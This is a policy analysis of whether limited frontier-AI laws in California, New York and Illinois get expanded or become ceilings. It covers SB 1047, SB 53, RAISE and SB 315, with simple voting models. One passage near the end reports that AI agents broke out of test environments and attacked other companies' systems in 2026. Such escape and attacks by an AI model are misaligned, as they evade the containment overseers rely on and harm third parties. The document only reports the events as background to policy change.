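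By contrast, early radio broadcasters wanted regulation, faced little opposition and had no reason to expect to lose influence. The Radio Act of 1927 therefore gave a new commission wide discretion, limited mainly by a duty to serve the public interest. Congress kept this approach when it replaced the commission in 1934. In 1943 the Supreme Court allowed the new agency to regulate broadcasting networks, although the statute did not explicitly mention that power.

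Anyone who fears expansion should worry about the radio case, because confident sponsors have little reason to write a tight law. But in de Figueiredo's model, groups scrap each other's programs and never enlarge them. Moderates may have trouble with colleagues in their own party who want more, so they can be the weak group even in a party that always wins.

### Advocates who fear that a weak law will become a ceiling

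Suppose an advocate values no law at 0, a limited law at 2 and a broad law at 10. The advocate thinks the broad law has a 40% chance of passing if the limited one fails, but only a 20% chance if the limited one passes, because legislators will think they have dealt with the problem. Rejecting the limited law has an expected value of 0.4 × 10, or 4.0. Accepting it has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6, so the advocate should vote against the limited law even though they prefer it to no law.

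If B is the value of the broad law and a the value of the limited one, the advocate should accept the limited law when

p1 > (p0·B − a) / (B − a),

where p1 and p0 are again the chances of the broad law if the limited one passes and if it fails. The table uses the values above.

| Chance of the broad law if the limited law fails | Chance needed if it passes | Largest fall the advocate should tolerate |
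|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 75% | 5 points |

An advocate who gives the broad law less than a 20% chance should take the limited one even if it would rule out a broader one later. Holding out makes most sense when a broad law already looks likely. Weakening the bill also makes holding out more tempting. If the limited law were worth 1 instead of 2, the advocate in the second row would need a 33% chance of getting the broad law later.

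In 1969, Michael Foot and other left-wing Labour MPs who wanted to abolish the House of Lords helped defeat their own government's bill to weaken it. According to Buisseret and Bernhardt, the MPs opposed the bill partly because reform might have made the Lords more legitimate and longer-lived. Thirty years later, another Labour government removed most of the hereditary members, but the chamber survived.

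Buisseret and Bernhardt also cite TheClean.org, an American coalition for renewable energy that opposed a 2009 bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions. The coalition asked how anyone would mobilize the public for the necessary further steps once President Obama had signed a supposedly landmark law. The House passed the bill, but it never became law. The abolitionists and TheClean.org both saw the danger of settling for too little, but they may have been too hopeful about what would follow if they refused.

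### The same fear in the AI debate

Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, founders of the nonprofit Transparency Coalition, admired SB 1047 when Senator Wiener introduced it. By August 2024, the bill no longer created a Frontier Model Division, and they complained that the Attorney General could sue a developer only after a model had caused harm. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) compared this to waiting for an oil spill before acting against a negligent drilling company. They feared that legislators would believe SB 1047 "took care of all that" and ignore AI in later sessions. But they hoped that the bill, if it passed, would become a foundation for later laws, and they did not ask legislators to reject it.

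Governor Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047 the next month. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and Newsom (2024) wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. That false sense of security would keep stronger laws from passing only if it also led the public to stop asking for them. Newsom did not say that it would, and he promised that California would not abandon its responsibility to act.

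The false-security argument probably did not decide the veto. In his veto message, Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of large models, so he thought it demanded too much as well as covering too little. A year later he signed SB 53, which he said "does a little, not enough." That law also focuses on the largest developers but demands much less of them.

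The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes that remark in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI calls SB 53 a good first step for California but objects that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments. A company could publish a plan to do almost nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new plan. Even if a company finds that a model it has released poses a serious risk of catastrophe, SB 53 does not require it to reduce that risk.

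ARI argues that California can fix these gaps fairly easily because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and SB 53 requires an annual report on whether key definitions need updating. Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree on the change. If Congress passed the same text, a first step in California could therefore become the limit of federal regulation.

ARI's remedy is to let a federal agency change which models and developers the law covers and which incidents they must report. People who fear expansion want to remove this power, known as delegated rulemaking. A drafter may therefore lose moderates by including it to win over advocates, or lose advocates by leaving it out.

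A federal law that preempts state laws can also directly limit how strong regulation gets, whatever the public wants. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. A month later, Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) warned that a draft bill from Anthropic could prevent stronger regulation when there seemed to be a very good opportunity for it. Advocates find a weak bill harder to accept when they see a good chance of passing a stronger one.

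### Legislators who fear their own voters

Some legislators who reject a bill that gives them only part of what they want may be protecting their seats. *Rejecting Compromise, Getting Gridlock* (Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, 2020) gives an example of legislators turning down a compromise, a bill to conserve the San Rafael Swell, an area of public land in Utah. The bill failed despite broad support, and some of its critics thought it did not go far enough. In an earlier survey, *Legislative Holdouts* (2014), more than a quarter of state legislators said they would vote against a proposal that was closer to what they wanted than current law.

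The ceiling fear could explain those answers, but so could fear of punishment. In another chapter, *Legislators Reject Half-Loaf Compromises Because They Fear Voter Retribution*, the same researchers find that state legislators are 21 percent less likely to vote for a compromise if they think voters are very likely to punish them for it. In survey experiments, Anderson and colleagues found that most voters, including most primary voters, reward compromise, but that primary voters from the legislator's own party who oppose the deal punish it. Legislators worried about those voters have good reason to say that a weak law would block a strong one, whether or not they believe it.

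### Two opposite forecasts about one bill

A moderate who rejects a limited law for fear that it will be expanded thinks it makes a broad law more likely, while an advocate who rejects it for fear that it will block stronger laws thinks the opposite. If they mean the same broad law over the same period, at most one is right, and both are wrong if the limited law makes no difference. But they may have different laws in mind, in which case both could be right. A disclosure law could lead to more paperwork for start-ups, as the moderate fears, while making binding safety standards for the largest companies less likely, as the advocate fears.

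The two fears can together defeat a bill that would survive either one alone. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 30 want no law, 40 want the limited law, and 30 want a broad law but prefer the limited one to nothing. If members voted only on its merits, the limited law would get 70 votes. If 11 of the 40 withdraw support because they fear expansion, it still passes with 59. If 10 of the 30 who want a broad law also withdraw because they fear the limited one will block it, it fails with 49.

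The bill can fail this way even when the advocate and the opponent would both vote for it if they shared a forecast. The opponent from the earlier examples gains 2 from the limited law and loses 10 from the broad one. He and the advocate above both put the chance of the broad law at 40% if the limited one fails. The opponent should accept the limited law if its passage would leave that chance below 50%, and the advocate should accept it if the chance would stay above 25%. If they agreed on any figure between 25% and 50%, both would vote yes. But if the opponent expects a 55% chance after passage and the advocate expects 20%, both vote no.

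### What would show which forecast is better?

Experiments on voluntary measures give some support to the forecast that a limited law will become a ceiling on regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

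But *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which announced changes to corporate practices could increase public support for laws requiring those practices, though the effects depended on people's politics. The announcements may have shown people that there was a problem to regulate. Neither set of experiments tested a limited law. Such a law might reassure people more than a company's promise does, or it might persuade them that regulation is normal.

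Researchers could repeat these experiments with a law. They could tell a random half of a group of legislators or voters that a disclosure law had passed, tell the other half that it had failed, and ask everyone about the same broad law. But this would measure attitudes only soon after the news, and a law may take years to become a ceiling or to stop being one.

The land conservation votes described earlier are closer to a real test. Their results fit the ceiling forecast, but some places may have passed fewer measures later because they had already bought the land they wanted. A similar comparison for AI would need many states that narrowly passed or rejected a limited law, and too few states have done so.

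After the veto of SB 1047, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that some of the bill's supporters were considering an alliance with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation to seek a much broader law. Ball feared that governments find it too easy to keep adding disclosure forms, but he still suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on matters such as audits and transparency. The legislature's next frontier AI law was SB 53, so the veto led to a weaker law than the bill some advocates already considered too weak.

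When a limited law passes, researchers could record whether legislators who oppose a stronger bill cite the existing law as a reason to do nothing more, and whether the stronger bill's supporters present it as an extension of that law. Before the vote on a limited bill, both camps could also write down how likely they think a specified broad law is within five years if the limited bill passes and if it fails. We could check only one of each camp's two forecasts for each bill, but over many bills we could see whose forecasts were closer.

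## What did the fear do to the AI bills in California, New York and Illinois?

Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois passed four bills on frontier AI, and three of them became law. Opponents of each bill warned that it might later be expanded, and they usually objected to its existing requirements too. Sponsors made some changes that would have made expansion harder and others that only reduced companies' obligations.

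### SB 1047 and the Frontier Model Division

Senator Wiener published an outline of SB 1047 in 2023 and texted it to investors and technology executives, but few replied. The bill also drew almost no response for three months after he introduced it in February 2024, he told the law scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein on their podcast, *Scaling Laws* (2025).

The bill would have required developers to set up safety programs before training a covered model and to assess its risks before releasing it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Outside auditors would have checked the assessments, and the Frontier Model Division would have overseen the process.

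In May, a coalition objected, in a letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), that developers would have to determine that a model was safe before training it, and that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. Start-ups soon joined the opposition. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that they feared liability, the loss of open-source models and a Division that could set safety standards on its own.

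In an August letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill's reach could expand. The Division could have changed the definition of a covered model from 2027, and the firm saw "no guarantee that it will constrain its own authority." It compared the bill's thresholds to 1990s export controls on supercomputers, whose limits were low enough to cover today's smartphones. But coverage of start-ups was only one of the letter's seven main complaints, which also included criminal penalties for perjury, new civil liability and the duty to be able to shut a model down.

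In July, Anthropic (2024) had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It said people reasonably worried that the Division would have "very wide latitude" and might harm start-ups because of its "political agenda." Anthropic wanted to abolish the Division and let an existing agency raise the threshold for coverage. It also wanted companies to decide what went into their safety plans, and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

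Legislators accepted much of this in August. They removed the Division and the criminal penalties for perjury, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). They also limited the largest fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, as Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains. The final bill applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune, and no agency could lower those minimums.

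The newsletter From the New World exaggerated when it complained that the Division was gone "in name only" because a Board of Frontier Models remained. The board could not bring cheaper models under the law. But the amended bill did increase the state's power over auditors. The Division's guidance for them had not been mandatory, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Under the amended bill, the state's Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for auditors, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

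The amendments are nearly a test of who feared only that the law would expand. Anthropic softened its position, saying in a second letter that the bill could meaningfully improve society's ability to prevent serious risks, though it still disliked the new power over auditors (Anthropic, 2024). But the company had also won its argument about fines, so we can't tell whether that or a reduced fear of expansion mattered more.

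Other opponents still objected, on grounds that removing the Division did not address. A week after the amendments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, calling it premature and a duplicate of federal work. OpenAI also told Wiener that the issue belonged at the federal level, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

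Some opponents may have kept fearing powers that the bill no longer contained. Mowshowitz cites an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that the state could not lower the $100 million threshold. Wiener said on the podcast that both opponents and supporters had described a far more expansive bill than the real one. Some claims about the text were simply wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes a claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, when a perjury conviction would have required a statement they knew to be false.

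The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to Wiener's office. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His main objections were to the bill as written. The fear of expansion had led to the removal of the bill's regulator, but there is no good evidence that it caused the veto.

### A bigger bill or a smaller one?

After the veto, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk from AI should "join a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill" that also took up other groups' concerns. Dean Ball quoted the post in Hyperdimensional and took it as a sign that some of the bill's supporters were threatening revenge.

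The alliance had already begun to form. Encode Justice, a youth group that cosponsored SB 1047, had recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support it. Ball noted that some of the actors dismissed the risk of catastrophe, and he thought they simply liked anything that hurt AI.

An opponent who expected this alliance to succeed had reason to regret the veto, because blocking the limited bill would have made a broad one more likely. But Wiblin had only raised the idea in a question, and Wiener narrowed his next bill instead. Newsom appointed experts to advise on a new law, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. While they worked, Wiener introduced SB 53 with only the two least controversial parts of the old bill, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

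The group's report endorsed most of what Newsom had vetoed but barely discussed legal liability, according to Transformer. Wiener then added the report's transparency recommendations to SB 53.

### SB 53 and the comparison with CEQA

Wiener described SB 1047 on the podcast as a liability law that "didn't fly" and SB 53 as a transparency law. He said SB 53 requires a company with no safety policy to admit that publicly, and he expected most companies to be too embarrassed to do so.

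Legislators narrowed even this smaller bill before passing it. They removed the Attorney General's rulemaking power, raised the revenue threshold and dropped independent audits that would not have begun until 2030. Transformer noted that without audits, the state would depend mostly on whistleblowers and incident reports to learn that a company had broken its promises.

Albergotti did not quote any company calling SB 53 a first step. In a letter to Newsom dated August 11, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), warned against inadvertently creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation." He was asking California to spare small developers from rules that large companies could more easily afford.

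Most of the letter was about duplication. Lehane wanted California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In a summary published the next day, OpenAI (2025) said that CEQA had made housing much harder to build "because its broader impacts weren't well understood." That is a complaint about unforeseen effects, which a law can have whether or not anyone later expands it. OpenAI did not say who would expand SB 53 or how, and the bill lacked the broad right to sue that helped CEQA grow.

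Other objections concerned the bill's text. Transformer reported that companies told Wiener's office SB 53 would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. An analyst writing for the trade group Chamber of Progress complained that the bill punished companies for missing paperwork instead of for causing harm. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down." If so, the company would have opposed SB 53 even with a guarantee that lawmakers would never expand it.

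Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), in the San Francisco Public Press, describes the law as one the legislature weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on June 12, 2025. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned for the bill, described the legislature's support as overwhelming and bipartisan.

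The bill was more ambitious than SB 53, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, even if they had no revenue. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

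The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 to lobby in New York that year. It also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other bills. One ad warned that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs. In a letter to Governor Kathy Hochul, Chamber of Progress said the bill had no clear rationale, concrete public benefit or demonstrated urgency. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* (2025) objected that the bill put duties on developers but not on anyone else who handles an AI model.

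Kevin Frazier was more concerned with what courts and other states would do. In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (Frazier, 2025), he wrote that experts had not agreed on which protections were "reasonable." State judges with little training in AI might misread the term in the first few cases, and later courts might feel bound by those rulings. In Lawfare, Frazier and Adam Thierer warned that if even a handful of states copied the bill, companies would need different auditors to apply different standards in each state.

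The RAISE Act became narrower after the New York legislature passed it. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following year. No law forces legislators to keep the agreement, but none have dared to break it, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). Governor Hochul had asked for such changes to about one in seven bills. The practice shows that an informal promise about a law's future can hold when the same people have to bargain again every year.

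Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, and the agreed amendments became law in March 2026. The maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also dropped a requirement for independent audits after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). These changes reduce the cost of the law itself, but they don't stop a later legislature from restoring the higher fines and the audit requirement.

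### Illinois SB 315

Illinois moved much faster. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced the text of SB 315 on May 13, 2026, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5 about a week later. The House then passed it 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 was largely the same as the California and New York laws and applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But it also required annual independent audits, which *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) identifies as the main difference from the other two laws. The auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan but don't assess the quality of the plan.

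Opponents again predicted that the law would reach more companies over time. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, told legislators that small companies building on open-source models could meet the definition of a frontier developer. He added that as AI grows, "$500 million dollars in revenue is actually not that much money."

Supporters did little to calm this fear. Jonathan Iwry, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said the requirements should be a foundation for accountability, not its upper limit. At the signing, Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, called it a huge step but said "there's more we can do." He wanted outside experts to judge whether a model was safe enough to release (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

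The audits drew more practical objections. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said the original text would let his next-door neighbor serve as an auditor. Amendments then specified who could carry out an audit, what it had to include and how to protect company secrets. They also gave companies until 2028 to comply and stated that the bill created no civil liability. Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency contributed to the changes, which removed some Republicans' concerns.

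NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill. They argued that it was too early to require audits because there were no certified auditors or agreed standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

OpenAI's position changed more than Anthropic's. In 2024 it told Wiener to leave the matter to the federal government, and in 2025 it cited CEQA as a warning. But in April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that matching laws in three states could create a "de facto national direction of travel." In September the company endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments, according to Nair (2026). Nair connects that endorsement with the Hugging Face hack, but OpenAI had backed SB 315 before the hack.

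Companies do not always fear that states will copy one another's laws. OpenAI hoped states would do so closely enough to produce a single standard, while Frazier and Thierer expected them to copy RAISE and end up with conflicting rules. Even Kudon complained that the Illinois audits broke a principle that all three states would follow the same framework in the first year.

### Should critics have accepted the bills on offer?

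In June 2025, five days after RAISE passed, Salib argued that people who want targeted rules against AI catastrophes should support the ones legislators actually write. He was answering Ball, Frazier and Rozenshtein, who had opposed SB 1047, RAISE or both.

Salib wrote that most of the critics' objections would apply to any law. Every statute contains some vague terms, every enforcer has limited resources, and any fine hurts a small company more than a large one. Critics should therefore reject a bill only if they can describe a better one and have reason to expect Congress to offer it. Salib thought they met neither condition. The Trump administration opposed AI safety rules, and the average AI bill was much worse than these two, which covered only big spenders and barred private lawsuits.

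Salib also responded to the fear that a limited law would later be expanded. He argued that a first state law cannot create a patchwork, and that other states might find it easier to copy a good law than to write their own. He thought the similarity between RAISE and SB 1047 suggested that legislators had little appetite for draconian rules. If bad state laws did multiply, he argued, Congress could override them later.

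That last assurance is weaker than it looks. Salib expected no federal safety law for years, so he was relying on Congress to block state laws without replacing them. Within weeks, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to do so.

Ball and Rozenshtein's main objection, set out in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024), was that only the federal government should regulate AI models themselves. Better drafting by a state would not have resolved it. Rozenshtein pressed the point with Wiener on the podcast in October 2025. He said states could reasonably regulate data centers or the use of AI in hiring, but the way a company builds a frontier model affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California. Wiener replied that Congress had still not passed laws on data privacy or net neutrality, seven years after California had passed both.

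Frazier would presumably answer Salib that vague terms do more harm in this field, because courts might settle on a mistaken standard before experts agree on a good one. Salib thought uncertainty about the right standard favored flexible terms, since companies could then change their precautions as they learned. Who is right depends partly on how freely judges would let companies make those changes.

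Ball later accepted a smaller bill, SB 53. He told Transformer in 2025 that it would not settle most people's worries about AI, but "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." This suggests that he had objected to SB 1047 in particular rather than to all targeted bills.

Neither side was entirely right. Salib had warned that if such bills failed, a worse law or no law would probably follow. California went a year without a law and then passed one that Ball found more acceptable, so holding out worked for him. People who wanted companies to be liable for catastrophes waited a year and got a law without that liability. In New York, legislators passed the bill that Salib recommended, but the governor then negotiated a weaker version.

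### What the fear changed, and why three bills passed

The table separates changes that made expansion harder from those that reduced what a bill already required.

| Change | Bill | Made expansion harder? | Reduced the bill's own demands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division removed | SB 1047 | Yes | Somewhat |
| Largest fines limited to harm or imminent danger | SB 1047 | No | Yes |
| Liability for catastrophes left out | SB 53 | No | Yes |
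| Attorney General's power to redefine large developers removed | SB 53 | Yes | No |
| Revenue threshold raised to $500 million | SB 53 | Somewhat | Yes |
| Independent audits dropped | SB 53 and RAISE | No | Yes |
| Maximum fines cut by 90% | RAISE | No | Yes |

The fear of expansion helped shrink the California bills, mainly by prompting the removal of officials' power to widen them. Most of the other cuts were responses to objections to what the bills already required. The fear did not stop SB 53, RAISE or SB 315 from becoming law.

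Neither popularity nor party control explains why these three bills succeeded where SB 1047 failed. Wiener said polls had shown nearly 80% support for SB 1047, and both houses had passed it comfortably. Democratic control of the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states helped, since the bills faced nothing like the 60-vote hurdle in the US Senate, but Democrats had also controlled California when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

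The governors' involvement mattered more. Newsom could sign a bill based on advice from experts he had chosen, and Hochul could sign one whose final terms she had negotiated. The later laws also burdened the leading companies less. Most of these companies already published much of what SB 53 required, though not consistently, and the law did not make them liable for catastrophes. By the time Illinois acted, two other states had adopted the same framework and Congress had not offered an alternative, so Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to support a third state law, even one that brought back audits.

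## Were the state AI laws expanded once they had passed?

California has slightly expanded its frontier AI rules since Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it may soon expand them much further. In September 2026 the state enacted two laws on AI auditors, though neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. Newsom has since proposed much stronger powers over frontier models, and legislators have put many of them into bills.

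### Two laws on auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations," which assess AI models for safety.

The July version of SB 813 required a new state commission to write two kinds of standards for auditors to apply, one for compliance with state law and one for identifying systems that went well beyond it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a company would not be liable just for failing to meet a standard. But if someone sued over harm from an AI model, the court could consider the fact that the model had been audited.

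The California Chamber of Commerce asked whether these standards would remain advice, turn into "de facto regulatory benchmarks," or become necessary for complying with other laws. It also objected that the bill did not say whether the commission had to follow the usual rulemaking procedures, such as inviting public comment.

The two laws also weaken an argument against mandatory audits. Legislators had already dropped audits from SB 53, from a 2025 law on companion chatbots and from a bill on AI in health care. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber and other industry groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to audits was the lack of rules on who could conduct them and how. California is now writing those rules, so opponents will find it harder to say that audits are premature.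 In Volokh's example of street cameras, paying for the first step similarly makes the second one cheaper.

California already has a law requiring audits of one kind of AI company. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

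### What Newsom has proposed

Nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that Newsom wanted advice on requiring outside evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of the safety plans they must publish under SB 53. He also asked how to require a "kill switch" for shutting models down in an emergency, an idea from the bill he vetoed in 2024.

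The order brought in four outside experts and directed agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405. The resulting report came out on November 18. The table compares SB 53 with the report's main recommendations and with two bills. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the recommendations, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes the bills. Recursive self-improvement means an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

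| Subject | SB 53 | November report | Bills introduced December 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own plan | The state sets baseline standards for all AI companies | AB 1: developers must address severe risks before using or releasing a model |
| Independent testing | Not required | Required during training, development and deployment | AB 1: the state assigns evaluators to large developers |
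| Reporting | Safety plans and specified incidents | More kinds of incident | SB 27: monthly reports on how companies use their computing power |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power | The state can order an immediate shutdown | AB 1: the state can suspend a model's training, use or release |
| Recursive self-improvement | No limit | The state can cap it | SB 27: the state can limit computing power for frontier research |

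Only the SB 53 column describes an enacted law. The bills may change or fail, and a federal law could override them. If they pass in roughly their current form, California will have gone from a disclosure law to a broad law in about two years.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office enforces SB 53, is a sponsor of both bills. This fits Volokh's observation that people who enforce a law tend to favor broadening it. But AB 1 would give the emergency powers to the Office of Emergency Services, not to Bonta. He is also an elected politician responding to the same public alarm as everyone else.

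### A governor who changed his mind, and his successor

A sponsor's assurance that a law will stay limited may fail even if the sponsor stays in office, though people who fear expansion usually worry about successors. In California, the same governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, signed SB 53 in 2025 and proposed going much further in 2026. A company that took his veto as a guide to his later views would have been wrong within two years.

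Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes over in January. In September, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to Newsom's guidelines (LAist, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines*, 2026). After the election, Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). He promised to work with legislators on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority." His promise did not include a cap on recursive self-improvement.

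Newsom said on December 1 that he would issue another order the following week, so that agencies could prepare for AI laws he expected to pass within months. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He wanted a special session, which would let the laws take effect immediately, but Wolffe thought Becerra was more likely than Newsom to call it. When asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, Newsom bristled and said he was doing his job.

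The California proposals also count against the fear that a weak law will become a ceiling, since SB 53 has not stopped the state's leaders from asking for more. Newsom urged Congress to treat the new recommendations as a floor, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But the legislature has not yet passed any of the stronger duties for frontier developers, so it is too early to dismiss that fear.

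### How Illinois brought back the audits

Illinois expanded on the earlier state laws by passing a similar one that included independent audits, which legislators in California and New York had both removed from their frontier AI bills. The table draws on a comparison in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and on the fines and dropped audits described earlier.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
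|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Annual independent audit | Dropped | Dropped | Required from 2028 |

In every row, Illinois at least matches the stricter of the two earlier laws. It adopted New York's short reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations, and California's lower threshold for a catastrophe. However, some duties take effect later in Illinois. Large developers have until January 2028 to publish a safety plan, and no audits are due before then.

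A company that opposed SB 53 because other states might copy and expand it was therefore right. The same few companies operate in all three states, so removing audits in California and New York spared them only until another legislature acted. But the harm to them may be small, since the audits cover only compliance and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The July version of SB 813 also required California's commission to accept audits from elsewhere that met substantially similar requirements.

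Illinois may in turn have influenced California. In its analysis of SB 813, the Assembly committee described the Illinois audits in detail and argued that California's lack of an audit requirement was becoming more significant as other states, companies and federal policymakers came to support one. Some advocates also worked in both states. Secure AI Project, which helped shape the Illinois bill, now sponsors California's AB 1 and SB 27.

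Illinois's law is largely the same as California's and would have been harder to write without it. But its audit requirement did not come from any enacted frontier law. Illinois legislators could have found the idea in SB 1047 or in the original versions of SB 53 and RAISE, so states can borrow a provision from a bill even if the bill fails or the provision is removed.

### Would California have gone further without SB 53?

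A limited law does not necessarily cause the stronger law that follows it. Someone who opposed SB 53 in 2025 would care how much it raised the chance of California getting the powers it is now considering.

Most of the ideas are older than SB 53. The legislature had already approved outside audits and a shutdown requirement when it passed SB 1047. In March 2025, Newsom's earlier expert group recommended independent evaluation of AI models, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). Bauer-Kahan also introduced AB 1405 that year, before SB 53 became law. Legislators already believed the state should do these things before SB 53 passed, but they lacked a governor who would sign the bill.

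Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to public alarm. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. A researcher then resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and several industry leaders endorsed a call to slow development. President Trump called such proposals a "conspiracy," which made federal regulation look unlikely. Newsom cited federal inaction as a reason for California to act. SB 53 did not cause any of these events.

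The incidents are only part of the explanation, because some pressure for stronger rules came earlier. The state Senate had passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 before the July attack on Hugging Face. In January, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create an independent commission that could regulate frontier AI companies. The summer's events better explain why Newsom moved from voluntary standards to shutdown powers within weeks.

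SB 53 contains some machinery that could have led to its own expansion, but most of it seems to have played little part:

- **Annual review.** The first yearly report on the law's definitions is not due until January 1, 2027, so it could not have prompted the 2026 proposals.
- **Incident reports.** The California Legislature exempted these from the state's public records law, so they probably did little to alarm the public. Newsom's September order also asked how to make companies report incidents like the summer's hacks, which suggests that SB 53 did not clearly cover them.
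- **Agencies with expertise.** Newsom gave the work to the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services, both of which have roles under SB 53. But he could have asked them anyway, and he brought in outside experts to advise them.

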